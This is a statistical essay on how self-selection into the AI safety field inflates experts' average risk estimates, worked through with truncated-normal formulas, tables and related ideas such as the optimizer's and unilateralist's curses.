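*Censored and Truncated Data*, a chapter of an online textbook, simulates 10,000 cases in which the outcome averages 2 when an explanatory variable is zero, then discards every case with an outcome of 1 or less. An ordinary regression on the remaining cases puts that average at 4.645, with a standard error of 0.037. A reader who trusted that standard error would rule out the true value of 2 with near certainty. The noise has a standard deviation of 4, so the inverse Mills ratio predicts that the remaining cases average about 4.58 when the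 variable is zero, which is close to the regression's wrong estimate.

One proposed remedy is to report error bars that cover the total error. A passage quoted in *unrepresentative big surveys* (2021), a post on a statistics blog, attributes the paradox to error bars that cover only sampling error. The remedy is right in principle, but the total error can't be calculated from survey data alone. For the AI risk field, a pollster would also have to know how noisy people's estimates are and what share of the pool entered, and both are uncertain.

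The same post mentions the objection that a sample covering 99% of a population must be nearly right, even if it is somewhat biased. The model supports this. For shares above 50%, Groen Kennisnet's rule is to multiply the λ for the share left out by that share and divide by the share included. If 99% of the pool entered, λ would be 2.67 × 0.01/0.99, or about 0.027. With noise of 1.5, the entrants would then centre on 5.2% instead of 5%. But the bias depends on the fraction of the pool that enters, not the number of people, so ten thousand entrants from a pool of 67,000 are as biased as fifteen from a pool of a hundred.

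A small random sample of the pool would give a far better estimate than a complete survey of the field. In the reference case, even one person picked at random from the pool has an 88% chance of being closer to the benchmark, in log-odds, than the average of all the entrants. The average of ten such people would almost always be closer. That sample is hard to draw because nobody keeps a list of the people who considered the risk and stayed out. Polling the general public isn't a substitute, because most people have never examined the evidence and so don't belong to the pool.

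## How noise changes the bias

The reference case sets the noise at 1.5, but that figure is a guess, so it matters how the bias changes when people's errors are larger or smaller. The bias is σλ(α), so doubling the noise σ doubles the bias only if λ stays the same, and λ depends on the noise through α.

### A fixed share or a fixed cutoff

Suppose a foundation funds places in the field for the 150 most worried people in a pool of 1,000. The share entering is 15% however noisy the estimates are, so λ stays at about 1.56. Doubling the noise from 1.5 to 3 doubles the bias from 2.33 to 4.67 and raises the entrants' average from 35% to 85%. Halving the noise from 1.5 to 0.75 lowers the average to 14%. The least worried person to get a place has an estimate of about 20% when the noise is 1.5 and about 54% when it is 3.

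In the entry model, the number of places isn't limited, and everyone's cutoff stays at 20% when noise increases. If the noise doubles, more estimates land above the cutoff, and the field grows from 15% of the pool to 30%. The cutoff is now about half a standard deviation above the benchmark, instead of just over one. Selection is therefore less strict, so λ falls to 1.16 and the bias rises to 3.47 rather than doubling.

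The table shows both cases for a benchmark of 5%. All columns except the last use a fixed cutoff of 20%.

| Noise (σ) | Share entering | λ | Selection bias (σλ) | Entrants' average | Average if 15% always entered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.09% | 3.39 | 1.70 | 22% | 10% |
| 1 | 6% | 1.99 | 1.99 | 28% | 20% |
| 1.5 | 15% | 1.56 | 2.33 | 35% | 35% |
| 2 | 22% | 1.35 | 2.70 | 44% | 54% |
| 3 | 30% | 1.16 | 3.47 | 63% | 85% |

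With a fixed cutoff, raising the noise sixfold only doubles the bias, because λ falls by about two-thirds. The field grows far more, from about one person in 1,100 to three in ten.

Differences in noise can mislead anyone who compares expert estimates across risks. Suppose the evidence supports 5% for each of two dangers, and everyone's cutoff is 20%. The evidence on the first is detailed, so people's errors have a standard deviation of 0.5, while the evidence on the second is thin, so the standard deviation is 3. A survey of specialists would find an average of 22% for the first danger and 63% for the second, and the second field would have about 330 times as many members. An outsider might take the higher average and the larger field as signs of greater danger, though the two cases differ only in how hard the evidence is to read.

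### Why more noise always increases the bias

The bias rises with noise in every row of the table, and a short proof shows that it always does. More noise makes everyone's errors larger, which raises the entrants' average. It also lets in people whose errors are less extreme relative to the noise, which lowers λ, but this second effect is always smaller than the first.

We first need to know how λ changes with the standardised cutoff. When α rises slightly, the height of the bell curve at the cutoff changes at the rate −αφ(α), and the area beyond the cutoff shrinks at the rate φ(α). Applying the quotient rule to λ = φ(α)/(1 − Φ(α)) gives

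λ′(α) = λ(λ − α)

With the benchmark and cutoff fixed, α = (c − θ)/σ falls at the rate α/σ as the noise rises. The slope of the bias with respect to noise is therefore

d(σλ)/dσ = λ + σ · λ(λ − α) · (−α/σ) = λ[1 − α(λ − α)]

If the share entering were fixed, the slope would be λ. The other term adjusts for selection becoming more or less strict as the noise changes. In the reference case, λ is 1.56 and the adjustment is −0.84, so the slope is 0.72. Raising the noise from 1.5 to 1.6 adds about 0.07 to the bias, compared with 0.16 if the share were fixed.

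The slope is positive as long as α(λ − α) is less than 1. To show that it always is, we can use the variance of the entrants' estimates, which Greene gives in the same theorem as their average:

variance = σ²[1 − λ(λ − α)]

The variance among entrants is derived much like the average. Differentiating the bell curve twice gives φ″(z) = (z² − 1)φ(z), so the integral of (z² − 1)φ(z) from α to infinity is 0 − φ′(α), which equals αφ(α). Dividing by the share entering gives αλ as the average of z² − 1 among entrants, so z² averages 1 + αλ. Subtracting the square of the average, λ², gives a variance of 1 + αλ − λ², or 1 − λ(λ − α), in units of σ².

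The entrants' estimates are not all identical, so their variance must be positive, which means that λ(λ − α) is less than 1. Since λ is always greater than α, a positive α gives

α(λ − α) < λ(λ − α) < 1

If α is zero or negative, α(λ − α) is also zero or negative, and therefore less than 1. Since λ is always positive, the slope is positive for every benchmark, cutoff and level of noise.

The bias also rises faster as noise increases. With a cutoff of 20%, the slope is 0.48 when the noise is 0.5 and 0.77 when the noise is 3. When the noise is very large, the distance from benchmark to cutoff is small compared with the spread of estimates, so almost half the pool enters and each further unit of noise adds about 0.80 to the bias.

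### When the noise almost disappears

If people made no errors, nobody would overestimate the risk, so we might expect the bias to shrink to zero along with the noise. With a cutoff above the benchmark, it doesn't. Every entrant's estimate has to exceed 20%, however small the typical error is. As the noise falls, the remaining entrants cluster just above the cutoff. For small σ the bias is approximately

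(c − θ) + σ²/(c − θ)

The second term goes to zero, but the first stays at 1.56, so the entrants' average falls towards 20% and gets no closer to 5% than that.

As the noise shrinks to zero, so does the number of entrants. With noise of 0.25, a person would need an error of more than six standard deviations to enter, an error that about one in four billion people would have. If the pool included everyone on Earth, the field would have about two members, and they would put the risk at about 21%. With no noise, the field is empty, so it has no average estimate.

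A cutoff below the benchmark gives the opposite result. With a cutoff of 2% and noise of 1.5, about 74% of the pool enters and the entrants centre on 9%. If the noise falls to 0.5, 97% enter and they centre on 5.2%. As the noise approaches zero, everyone enters and the bias disappears. When the cutoff equals the benchmark, half the pool enters at every level of noise and the bias is 0.80σ, so it shrinks in proportion to the noise.

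So better evidence can't be expected to bring the field's average into line with what the evidence supports. If it reduced the noise in the reference case from 1.5 to 1, the share of people who choose to enter would fall from 15% to 6%, but their average risk estimate would only fall from 35% to 28%. This calculation holds the benchmark fixed, although real evidence would usually move it too. It also covers only people deciding afresh whether to enter, not whether existing members would leave.

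### The optimizer's curse

Noise has a similar effect when one person chooses among many options. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, considered a decision maker who estimates the value of several options and picks the one with the highest estimate. Even if each estimate is correct on average, the chosen option's estimate tends to be too high, because overestimating an option makes it more likely to be chosen.

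In their simplest example, three options are each worth exactly zero, and the estimates have normal errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so the expected disappointment is 0.85 standard deviations. The figure is 0.56 with two options and 1.54 with ten. If the errors doubled, the disappointment would double, just as the bias does when a fixed share of the pool enters.

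Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof that the average disappointment can never be negative. It compares the chosen option with the truly best one. The chosen option's estimate is at least as high as the best option's, and its true value is no higher, so its overestimate must be at least as large. The best option's overestimate averages zero, because which option is best depends only on the true values, not on the errors.

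The curse is weaker when the options' true values differ more, since errors are then less likely to change the ranking. With three options spaced one standard deviation apart, the decision maker picks the best one 73% of the time and the expected disappointment falls to 0.54. With a spacing of three standard deviations, it falls to 0.07. The original paper gave 0.22 for the one-standard-deviation case, but Smith and Winkler corrected it in 2007 after a reader's query led them to an error in their simulation. The old figures still appear in places such as Ben-Haim's notes. Shared errors also weaken the curse, because they raise or lower all the estimates together.

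A blog post, *The optimizer's curse* (2026), argues that if all the estimates are equally noisy and there is no other reason to favour any option, picking the one with the highest estimate is still the best available choice, and the mistake is to believe its estimate. In the entry model, however, if the evidence supports 5% and joining is only worthwhile above 20%, nobody should join, so each entrant has made a bad decision as well as a bad estimate.

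The post's author agreed with a commenter that the winner's curse has a similar structure. When several firms bid for a contract, the lowest bidder has probably underestimated the cost. Experienced bidders can allow for this, but people don't seem to do so by default. In four studies, *Good Choice, Bad Judgment* found that students and managers behaved as if unaware that overestimating an option makes them more likely to choose it, so they were too optimistic about their choices. This is some evidence for the entry model's assumption that people take their own estimates at face value. Smith and Winkler's remedy was to treat each estimate sceptically by mixing it with a prior estimate, a form of shrinkage.

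### A ranking of existential threats

The curse could be severe for existential risks, because the estimates are so noisy. In June 2026, titotal, in *Are top existential risk estimates 50,000 times too high?*, simulated a researcher who estimates the probability that each of 100 threats will wipe out humanity and then ranks them. Each run has four steps:

1. The program draws a true probability for each threat from a power law, with a minimum of 1 in 10 million. Threats at least ten times as dangerous are ten times as rare.
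2. It multiplies each true probability by a random error. The errors follow a log-normal distribution with a standard deviation of two orders of magnitude, so about 68% of the estimates are within a factor of 100 of the truth.
3. It reduces any estimate above 100% to exactly 100%.
4. It picks the threat with the highest estimate and compares that estimate with the threat's true probability.

Over several thousand runs, the researcher overestimated the probability of the top threat by a median factor of about 60,000. In one run, the researcher estimated it at 6.64% when the true probability was 0.00002%.

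As a rule of thumb, titotal found that the overestimate grew about 100-fold for each additional order of magnitude in the standard deviation of the errors. The median overestimate also grew with the number of threats, from around 1,000-fold for 10 threats to a million-fold for 1,000. Even when the researcher underestimated the average threat by a factor of 1,000, the estimate for the top threat was still about ten times too high.

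Another version of the simulation combined 50 "grounded" threats, whose estimates had errors of one order of magnitude, and 50 "speculative" threats, whose estimates had errors of two. The true risks in both groups came from the same distribution. In the median case, the top speculative threat looked 175 times as dangerous as the top grounded one, but the grounded threat was actually about four times as dangerous as the speculative one. This resembles the earlier example of two fields with the same benchmark and different noise, except that here the ranking can also be reversed.

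titotal described the results as highly uncertain and listed several weaknesses. Nobody can check the simulation against true extinction probabilities. The power law was the assumption titotal thought most likely to be wrong, since the evidence for it comes mostly from comparing events of one kind, such as small and large earthquakes, rather than different kinds of threat. The simulation also leaves out correlations between errors, which would probably reduce the overestimate. Some combinations of inputs remove the curse altogether, for example few threats, small errors, large differences in true risk and a strong bias towards optimism. And titotal added that a threat can be worth preventing even if it wouldn't kill everyone.

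A commenter, dan.pandori, objected that the choice of inputs fully explained the result. The true risks in the simulation mostly differ by a factor of about 100, while the estimates' errors range over about eight orders of magnitude. A rough calculation supports the objection. If all 100 threats were equally dangerous, the largest of the 100 errors would have a median of about 2.46 standard deviations, an overestimate of about 84,000-fold. So the 60,000-fold overestimate comes almost entirely from the size of the errors and the number of threats. In reply, titotal ran a version with smaller errors and a wider range of true risks. In one run, the most dangerous threat was seven orders of magnitude worse than the least dangerous. Over many runs, the median overestimate was still more than 100-fold.

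Another commenter, Jack_S, pointed out that the simulation assumes there are almost no serious threats. With titotal's settings, there is only about one chance in a thousand that any of the 100 threats has a true probability of 1% or more. titotal called the minimum probability arbitrary and wrote that it doesn't affect the size of the curse over the range explored. But the minimum does matter outside that range, because no estimate can exceed 100%. A threat with a true probability of 5% can be overestimated by a factor of 20 at most, and a 60,000-fold overestimate is only possible if the true probability is below 1 in 60,000. The simulation gives a good reason to distrust the top of a noisy ranking, but it can't show that the true risk from AI is tiny, because that is largely built into its assumptions.

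### A ranking compared with a cutoff

With errors as large as titotal's, entrants in the entry model would overstate the odds about 110-fold, far less than the 60,000-fold figure from the ranking. For small probabilities, titotal's errors of two orders of magnitude correspond to noise of about 4.6 in log-odds, three times the reference value. With that much noise and the usual cutoff of 20%, about 37% of the pool would enter, and their estimates would centre on 86%. The overstatement is smaller than in the ranking because the entrants include many people with moderate errors, whereas the ranking keeps only the most extreme of 100 estimates.

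Adding threats to a ranking makes the top estimate worse, because each new threat is another chance for a very large error, whereas adding people to the pool adds entrants without changing their expected average. As noise disappears, the top of a ranking becomes accurate, because the threat with the highest estimate is then the most dangerous one. A cutoff above the benchmark, however, still admits only people who overestimate the risk by at least 1.56 in log-odds, as long as it admits anyone.

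Both kinds of selection could affect the same field. titotal suggested that early rankings may have overestimated AI risk and that later researchers, who knew and influenced each other, inherited the error. Jack_S disputed this history, arguing that many people from separate intellectual backgrounds had identified the risk independently. If titotal is right, the inherited error would have raised the whole pool's estimates before anyone decided whether to join, and the bias from entry would add to it.

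## How the height of the cutoff changes the bias

If everyone's cutoff rises, for example because pay improves in other careers, fewer people enter and their average estimate goes up. The table shows by how much, with the benchmark at 5% and the noise at 1.5.

| Cutoff | Share entering | Selection bias | Entrants' average | Distance from cutoff to average (log-odds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 86% | 0.38 | 7% | 2.03 |
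| 5% | 50% | 1.20 | 15% | 1.20 |
| 10% | 31% | 1.71 | 23% | 0.96 |
| 20% | 15% | 2.33 | 35% | 0.78 |
| 50% | 2.5% | 3.51 | 64% | 0.57 |
| 80% | 0.2% | 4.77 | 86% | 0.44 |

A cutoff of 1% excludes only the least worried 14% of the pool but raises the average to 7%. The bias grows as the cutoff rises, but more slowly. In log-odds, raising the cutoff from 5% to 50% is an increase of 2.94, and it increases the bias by 2.31.

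### Why the bias rises more slowly than the cutoff

The quotient rule gave the slope of the inverse Mills ratio as λ′(α) = λ(λ − α). The same formula follows from counting who drops out when the cutoff rises by a small amount h, measured in units of noise. Because λ is the hazard rate, a fraction λh of the entrants no longer qualify. All of them were at the cutoff, which is λ − α below the entrants' average, so losing them raises the average by λh × (λ − α).

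In the reference case, raising the cutoff by 0.01 standard deviations excludes 1.56% of entrants, who were 0.52 standard deviations below the average. This raises the average by 0.0081 standard deviations, 81% of the rise in the cutoff. The proportion is the same in log-odds, because converting to log-odds multiplies both rises by the standard deviation of the noise.

The slope is always positive, because λ is positive and exceeds α. *When Should a Principal Delegate to an Agent in Selection Processes?* (2025) reaches the same conclusion by comparing integrals. The slope is also always less than 1, since otherwise the entrants' variance would not be positive. So

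0 < λ′(α) < 1

and a higher cutoff always raises the bias, but by less than the cutoff itself rises.

The slope increases with the cutoff, from 0.34 at a cutoff of 1% to 0.64 at 5%, 0.81 at 20% and 0.88 at 50%. *Convolution of beta prime distribution* (2021) proves that it never stops increasing, and uses this to derive an inequality that Sampford published in 1953. Sampford's inequality is the left-hand side of

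(3α + √(α² + 8))/4 < λ < (α + √(α² + 4))/2

The right-hand side comes from solving λ(λ − α) < 1 for λ. In the reference case the two limits are 1.53 and 1.65, and the true value is 1.56. With a cutoff of 50% the limits are 2.33 and 2.38, and the true value is 2.34. One can therefore estimate λ quite well with a pocket calculator and no table of the normal distribution.

### Entrants under a very high cutoff

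Since λ(λ − α) is less than 1, λ exceeds α by less than 1/λ, which for a positive α is less than 1/α. *Uniqueness of Replica-symmetric Saddle Point for Ising Perceptron* (2025), a paper about a simple model of a neural network, proves nearly the same limit using integration by parts. For large α the limit is also a good approximation:

λ ≈ α + 1/α

This approximation is the first stage of Laplace's continued fraction, and it is too inaccurate to use in the reference case. With a cutoff of 95%, α is 3.93, and the approximation gives 4.18 against a true value of 4.16.

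In log-odds, 1/α becomes σ²/(c − θ), the amount by which entrants' estimates exceed a high cutoff on average. This excess shrinks as the cutoff rises because a normal curve falls proportionally faster further into its tail, so almost everyone who clears a very high cutoff only just clears it. With a cutoff of 95%, about one person in 23,000 would enter, and the entrants' estimates would centre on 96.4%. With a heavier-tailed distribution, the average excess can instead grow as the cutoff rises.

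So if very few people in the pool enter, their average estimate reflects the height of the cutoff much more than the evidence.

### The average barely responds to new evidence

Suppose new research doubles the risk that the evidence supports, from 5% to 10%, and a new cohort decides whether to enter. Everyone's estimate rises, which pushes the entrants' average up. But people who would have been just below the cutoff are now just above it, and they pull the average down. The formula for the entrants' average contains the benchmark twice:

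entrants' average = θ + σλ((c − θ)/σ)

Raising the benchmark θ by a small amount adds that amount to the first term and subtracts a fraction λ′ of it from the second, so the average rises by only 1 − λ′ times the change in θ. In the reference case, 1 − λ′ is about 0.2, so a small change in the cutoff moves the average about four times as much as an equal change in θ. Since 1 − λ′ is also the entrants' variance divided by the pool's, the more closely entrants agree with each other, the less their average responds to evidence.

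The next table keeps the cutoff at 20% and the noise at 1.5.

| Benchmark | Share entering | Entrants' average |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6% | 30% |
| 2.5% | 6% | 32% |
| 5% | 15% | 35% |
| 10% | 29% | 39% |
| 20% | 50% | 45% |

If the evidence supported a 20% risk instead of 1%, the field would have about thirty times as many members, but their average estimate would be only 1.5 times as high.

This makes comparisons between cohorts hard to interpret. Suppose a pollster surveys people who joined the field in two different years and finds averages of 35% and 39%. She might conclude that little had happened, when in fact the benchmark had doubled. The same rise could also occur with no change in the evidence, if the cutoff went up from 20% to about 24%. With 100 people from each cohort, such a survey would more often than not find no statistically significant change, because the difference is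 0.17 in log-odds and the sampling error has a standard deviation of about 0.10.

Following the same people over time would work better, because people who were just below the cutoff can't join the group and lower its average. If new evidence doubles the benchmark and existing members respond as everyone else does, their average rises from 35% to about 53%. They may respond less if they are attached to their old estimates.

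### Counting the field

The number of entrants changes far more with the evidence than their average estimate does. A small rise in the benchmark increases the share who enter by a proportion equal to λ/σ times the rise. In the reference case λ/σ is about 1.04, so adding 0.1 to the benchmark's log-odds brings in roughly 10% more people but raises their average by only 0.02. A headcount might therefore be a better guide to the evidence than a survey of opinions, if other causes of growth could be ruled out.

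*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025) estimates that about 1,100 full-time equivalents worked on AI safety in 2025, up from about 400 in 2022. (Two people working half-time make one full-time equivalent.) Technical research grew from 300 to 600, and policy, governance and advocacy grew from 100 to 500. McAleese listed the organisations in the field, looked at their team pages, LinkedIn and research output, and made what he called an intuitive guess for each.

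Part of the growth comes from better counting. The 2025 list includes organisations that the 2022 list missed, and a commenter noticed that McAleese's estimates for earlier years had also risen. The estimate for 2016, for example, went from below 50 technical researchers to more than 100. The commenter suspected that McAleese was still undercounting by 50–100%. McAleese replied that the earlier figures had also risen because the new model makes a simplification: it gives each organisation its present staff for every year since it was founded.

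The definition of safety work also matters. According to *Safety's rounding error*, Mentat's summary of Olson's March 2026 column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, she counted about 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. McAleese's lists contain only 105 people at those companies. OpenAI accounts for much of the difference, with about 200 people in Olson's count and 25 in McAleese's. Six months of hiring is unlikely to explain that gap, so the two were probably counting different kinds of work.

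To calculate λ from a headcount, we also need the size of the pool, which nobody knows. If it is 100,000, the share entering rose from 0.4% to 1.1%, and λ fell from 2.96 to 2.63. The field almost tripled, yet λ fell by only about a tenth. We can check the assumed pool against *Identifying the AI Development Workforce*, a June 2026 study by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The study put the number of people who develop AI systems in the United States at about 519,000. Many of them have presumably never formed an estimate of the risk, and so aren't in the pool, but the pool also includes people in other countries and other professions.

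| Assumed pool | Share entering, 2022 | Share entering, 2025 | λ, 2022 | λ, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 4% | 11% | 2.15 | 1.71 |
| 100,000 | 0.4% | 1.1% | 2.96 | 2.63 |
| 519,000 | 0.08% | 0.2% | 3.44 | 3.15 |

Errors in the headcount also have a modest effect. If the field really had 2,200 members in 2025, λ for a pool of 100,000 would be 2.39 instead of 2.63.

With a benchmark of 5% and noise of 1.5, a share of 1.1% implies a cutoff of about 62%. That seems implausibly high, since someone who puts the risk of catastrophe at 50% would probably still think it high enough to work on. More likely, most people above the cutoff stay out for other reasons, such as failing to find a job or lacking the right skills. If only one in ten of them gets in, and their chances don't depend on their estimates, then 11% of the pool is above the cutoff and λ is 1.71. Dividing the headcount by the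 pool therefore overestimates λ whenever other obstacles keep people out.

### Three causes of growth

A field can grow because the cutoff falls, because the pool expands or because the evidence becomes more worrying. The table starts from the reference case with a pool of about 2,700, which produces 400 entrants. Each change in the table is large enough to raise that number to 1,100 on its own.

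| Change | Share entering | Selection bias | Entrants' average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (400 entrants) | 15% | 2.33 | 35% |
| Cutoff falls from 20% to 7% | 41% | 1.42 | 18% |
| Pool grows from 2,700 to 7,400 | 15% | 2.33 | 35% |
| Benchmark rises from 5% to 15% | 41% | 1.42 | 42% |

Lowering the cutoff adds 700 people whose estimates are all between 7% and 20%, which halves the average. If the 700 come from a bigger pool instead, they have the same mix of estimates as the original entrants, so the average stays the same. A higher benchmark raises the average but reduces the bias, because people need a smaller error to reach the cutoff.

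If only one of these changes had happened, someone who knew the headcount and the average could tell which one. But several usually happen together. A lower cutoff and a higher benchmark both bring people in, and their effects on the average can cancel out, so the field would look as if only the pool had grown.

cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026) lists programmes that take people from outside the usual academic and company routes. They pay a stipend, cover costs or charge nothing, and several are meant for people changing careers. These programmes lower the cutoff by reducing what a newcomer has to give up. McAleese's lists include new government bodies such as the European AI Office, which has an estimated 50 people. A civil servant who moves there because it is a good job may not face any cutoff.

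Publicity mostly enlarges the pool. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #81*, reported that public attention to AI risk surged after the researcher Jacob Coxon announced on September 9, 2026 that he had resigned from Anthropic over the danger of human extinction. Calls for a slowdown by the heads of AI companies added to the attention. Perrigo (2026), in *The AI Tipping Point*, described growing alarm inside the industry. Someone who started thinking about the risk because of this news has joined the pool. But if she reasonably treats the resignation as a sign of what insiders know, it is also evidence and raises the benchmark. A headcount a year later would show that people had joined, but not which of these effects had brought them in.

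### The unilateralist's curse

In the unilateralist's curse, one person is enough to act for a whole group, so the size of the group matters much more. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) gives the example of Thomas Austin, a landowner who released a couple of dozen European rabbits in Australia in 1859. Rabbits overran the country because just one of the many people who could have introduced them thought it was a good idea.

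If each of N people has a probability p of wrongly judging a harmful step to be worthwhile, the probability that at least one does is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

With p at 16%, this gives 58% for five people and 97% for twenty.

In the entry model, by contrast, a larger pool leaves the expected bias unchanged if the cutoff stays the same. It increases the bias only if the number of places is fixed and they go to the people with the highest estimates, because the extra competition then works like a higher cutoff. The table uses the reference benchmark and noise, with either a cutoff of 20% or 150 places.

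| Pool | Entrants with a 20% cutoff | Their average | Average if 150 places go to the most worried | Typical highest estimate in the pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 150 | 35% | 35% | 87% |
| 10,000 | 1,500 | 35% | 70% | 94% |
| 100,000 | 15,000 | 35% | 87% | 97% |

The final column is the one that matters for the unilateralist's curse. If anyone in the pool could take a drastic step alone, such as sabotaging a data centre, the person with the highest estimate would be the most likely to do it, and that estimate would be higher in a larger pool.

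Real employers look for skill rather than simply hiring the most worried applicants. If skill is unrelated to the errors in people's risk estimates, competition for jobs makes the entrants more skilled without making them more biased. But if interviewers took strong concern as a sign of commitment, the 150 places would go partly to the people with the highest estimates, and the average would lie somewhere between the two columns.

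One remedy for the unilateralist's curse would make a survey of the field more misleading. Bostrom and colleagues suggested that when several people could each act alone, each should demand stronger evidence before acting. In their example, the true value of an action and the errors in judging it both have a standard deviation of 1. Four people should then act only on estimates above 1, although a person deciding alone could use a threshold of 0. The higher threshold makes harmful actions rarer. In the entry model, it means fewer people join by mistake, but it also raises the average estimate of those who still enter. If everyone in the reference pool raised their cutoff from 20% to 50%, the field would shrink by five-sixths and its average estimate would rise from 35% to 64%.

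Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepted the argument but thought that institutions often keep the damage small. In his example, a researcher finds a molecule that might treat malaria, but a computer screening flags possible side effects. She should usually pass it on anyway, because drug development has many later stages that can catch dangers. Similarly, most new businesses fail, but society benefits from people trying. Armstrong considered the curse most serious for unlikely disasters, poorly regulated areas and new technologies, and he gave future AI as an example of all three.

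His point about entrepreneurs bears on whether entrants make a mistake by joining. Someone who overestimates the risk may still do useful work, for instance by showing that a feared failure doesn't occur. This is a fair objection to the assumption that an entrant's work achieves nothing unless the danger is real, but it doesn't make the field's average a better guide to the risk. A p(doom) figure can go straight from a survey into a policy paper, without a test like the clinical trials a promising molecule has to survive before anyone sells it as a drug.

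## Agreement among entrants and the opposite error of those who stay out

In the reference case, estimates have a standard deviation of 1.5 in log-odds across the pool but only 0.66 among entrants. Someone who surveyed the field would find a high average and a good deal of agreement about it. The cutoff produces both, so the agreement shouldn't make the average more believable.

### How closely entrants agree

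The formula for the entrants' variance came up in the proof that noise always increases the bias:

entrants' variance = σ²[1 − λ(λ − α)]

In the reference case λ(λ − α) is 0.805, so the entrants' variance is about a fifth of the pool's, and their standard deviation is 1.5 × √0.195, or 0.66.

The standard deviation among entrants is 0.60σ if half the pool enters, 0.41σ if 10% enter and 0.31σ if 1% enter. *A Partial Order on Uncertainty and Information* (Chen, 2011) proves that narrowing the range of a normal variable never increases its variance. The same holds for many other common distributions, but not for all. If 90 people estimate 5%, five estimate 50% and five estimate 98%, removing the 90 raises the standard deviation of the log-odds from 1.6 to 1.9.

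Another limit on the entrants' spread doesn't involve the noise. Petrella (2025), in *The Maximal Variance of Unilaterally Truncated Gaussian and Chi Distributions*, proved that the values above a cutoff in a normal distribution always have a standard deviation smaller than the distance from the cutoff to their average. The reference entrants average 0.78 above their cutoff, so their standard deviation must be below 0.78.

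Entrants agree more closely than the pool when estimates are measured in log-odds, but not when they are measured in percentages. The middle half of the pool has estimates between 1.9% and 13%, a range of 11 percentage points. The middle half of entrants has estimates between 25% and 43%, a range of 19 points. But the odds at the top of the range are 7.6 times those at the bottom for the pool, and only 2.3 times for entrants. A journalist who looked only at the percentages might conclude that the experts disagree more than everyone else.

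### The shape of the estimates

No entrant's estimate is below 20%. The estimates are most common just above 20% and thin out into a long upper tail, so they don't form a bell curve. About 95% of entrants have estimates between 20% and 67%.

The median follows from the share entering, p. Half of the entrants are above their median, so a fraction p/2 of the whole pool is above it, which gives

entrants' median = θ + σΦ⁻¹(1 − p/2)

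Φ⁻¹, the inverse of Φ, gives the point on the bell curve with a given fraction of the area below it. In the reference case p/2 is 0.075, the point with that fraction above it is 1.44, and the median is −2.94 + 1.5 × 1.44 = −0.78, or 31%. About 60% of entrants have estimates below the field's average of 35%.

Skewness measures this lopsidedness. It is 0 for a full bell curve and 2 for an exponential curve, which falls by the same proportion with every step. Petrella's formula gives a skewness of 1.33 for the reference case, and the value approaches 2 as the cutoff rises.

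### Why the agreement is not evidence of accuracy

Animal breeders use the same formula for the loss of variation. According to *Response to genomic selection*, selecting the top-scoring animals reduces the variance of their scores by a proportion k = i(i − x), where i is the selection intensity and x the standardised cutoff. In the notation used here, k is λ(λ − α). It is usually between 0.7 and 0.9, and it is 0.81 in the reference case. The formula doesn't include the accuracy of selection, so if a farmer scores her pigs with a worthless test and keeps the top 15%, their scores will be just as similar as if the test had been perfect.

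In the entry model, the error can be larger even when entrants agree more closely. In the next table, the cutoff stays at 20% and the noise at 1.5.

| Benchmark | Entrants' average | Selection bias | Entrants' standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 45% | 1.20 | 0.90 |
| 5% | 35% | 2.33 | 0.66 |
| 1% | 30% | 3.75 | 0.49 |

The further the benchmark lies below the cutoff, the larger the error a person needs to enter, and the more tightly entrants' estimates cluster just above the cutoff.

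People have good reasons to trust a consensus in other settings. *Models of Consensus for Multiple Agent Systems* (2013) cites a 1976 study by Libby in which the consensus judgement was correct more often than 42 of 43 individuals. It also cites Einhorn's argument that agreement is necessary but not sufficient for experts all to be right. In the reference case, only 40% of entrants are further from the benchmark than the average of all entrants. They all err in the same direction, so the average is more accurate only than the estimates above it.

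*When Do Institutions Beat Intelligence?* (2026), a paper on groups of AI models, notes that agreement is informative only under assumptions about both the independence and the distribution of judgements. Most warnings about expert consensus concern independence. In one of the paper's tests, for example, several reports all repeated the same wrong cue. The entrants in the basic model judge independently, but their agreement is still uninformative because the cutoff has removed most of the distribution.

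*Censored and Truncated Data* points out that anyone who ignores truncation will overstate the average and understate the variance. Both mistakes make low estimates look rarer than they are. Suppose a pollster treats the reference entrants as a fair sample of informed people and fits a bell curve to their answers, which have an average of −0.61 and a standard deviation of 0.66. She would conclude that about one informed person in 5,000 puts the risk at 5% or less, when half the pool does.

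Many people would make this mistake. In the experiments in *What you see*, a substantial fraction of participants used the average of a selected sample as their estimate for the whole population. Many of them did not think of the information they hadn't seen.

*The Paradox of Expert Opinion* gives a real example of specialists who disagree with most of their colleagues outside the field. In a survey of philosophers, 70% of philosophers of religion accepted or leaned towards theism, compared with 16% of all respondents. Specialists may know arguments that their colleagues don't, so selection may not explain the whole gap. But the 70% figure is still weak evidence for theism, because belief is a common reason for choosing to study religion.

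### The people who stay out

Removing everyone above the cutoff leaves a group whose errors average less than zero. The derivation repeats the one for entrants, except that the integral runs from minus infinity to α and comes to −φ(α). Dividing by the share who stay out, Φ(α), and converting to log-odds gives

outsiders' average estimate = θ − σφ(α)/Φ(α)

Greene's theorem also covers this case, and *Algorithmic Decision Making in the Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2018) gives the same formula and one for the variance. In the reference case, φ(α)/Φ(α) is 0.2326/0.8505, or 0.273, so the outsiders' bias is −0.41 and their estimates centre on 3.4%.

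The two biases are closely related. Multiplying each by the size of its group gives

(1 − Φ(α)) × σλ(α) = σφ(α)

Φ(α) × (−σφ(α)/Φ(α)) = −σφ(α)

The errors of entrants and outsiders sum to zero. In a pool of 1,000, about 150 entrants overestimate the risk by 2.33 on average, and about 850 outsiders underestimate it by 0.41 on average. Each group's errors total about 349, in opposite directions. The totals would cancel for any distribution of errors that averages zero across the pool, however people divide into two groups.

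The smaller group therefore has the larger average error, by a factor equal to the ratio of the group sizes, which is 5.7 in the reference case. AI Impacts made the same point about timelines, arguing that most of the bias should be in the selected group because the remaining group is much larger.

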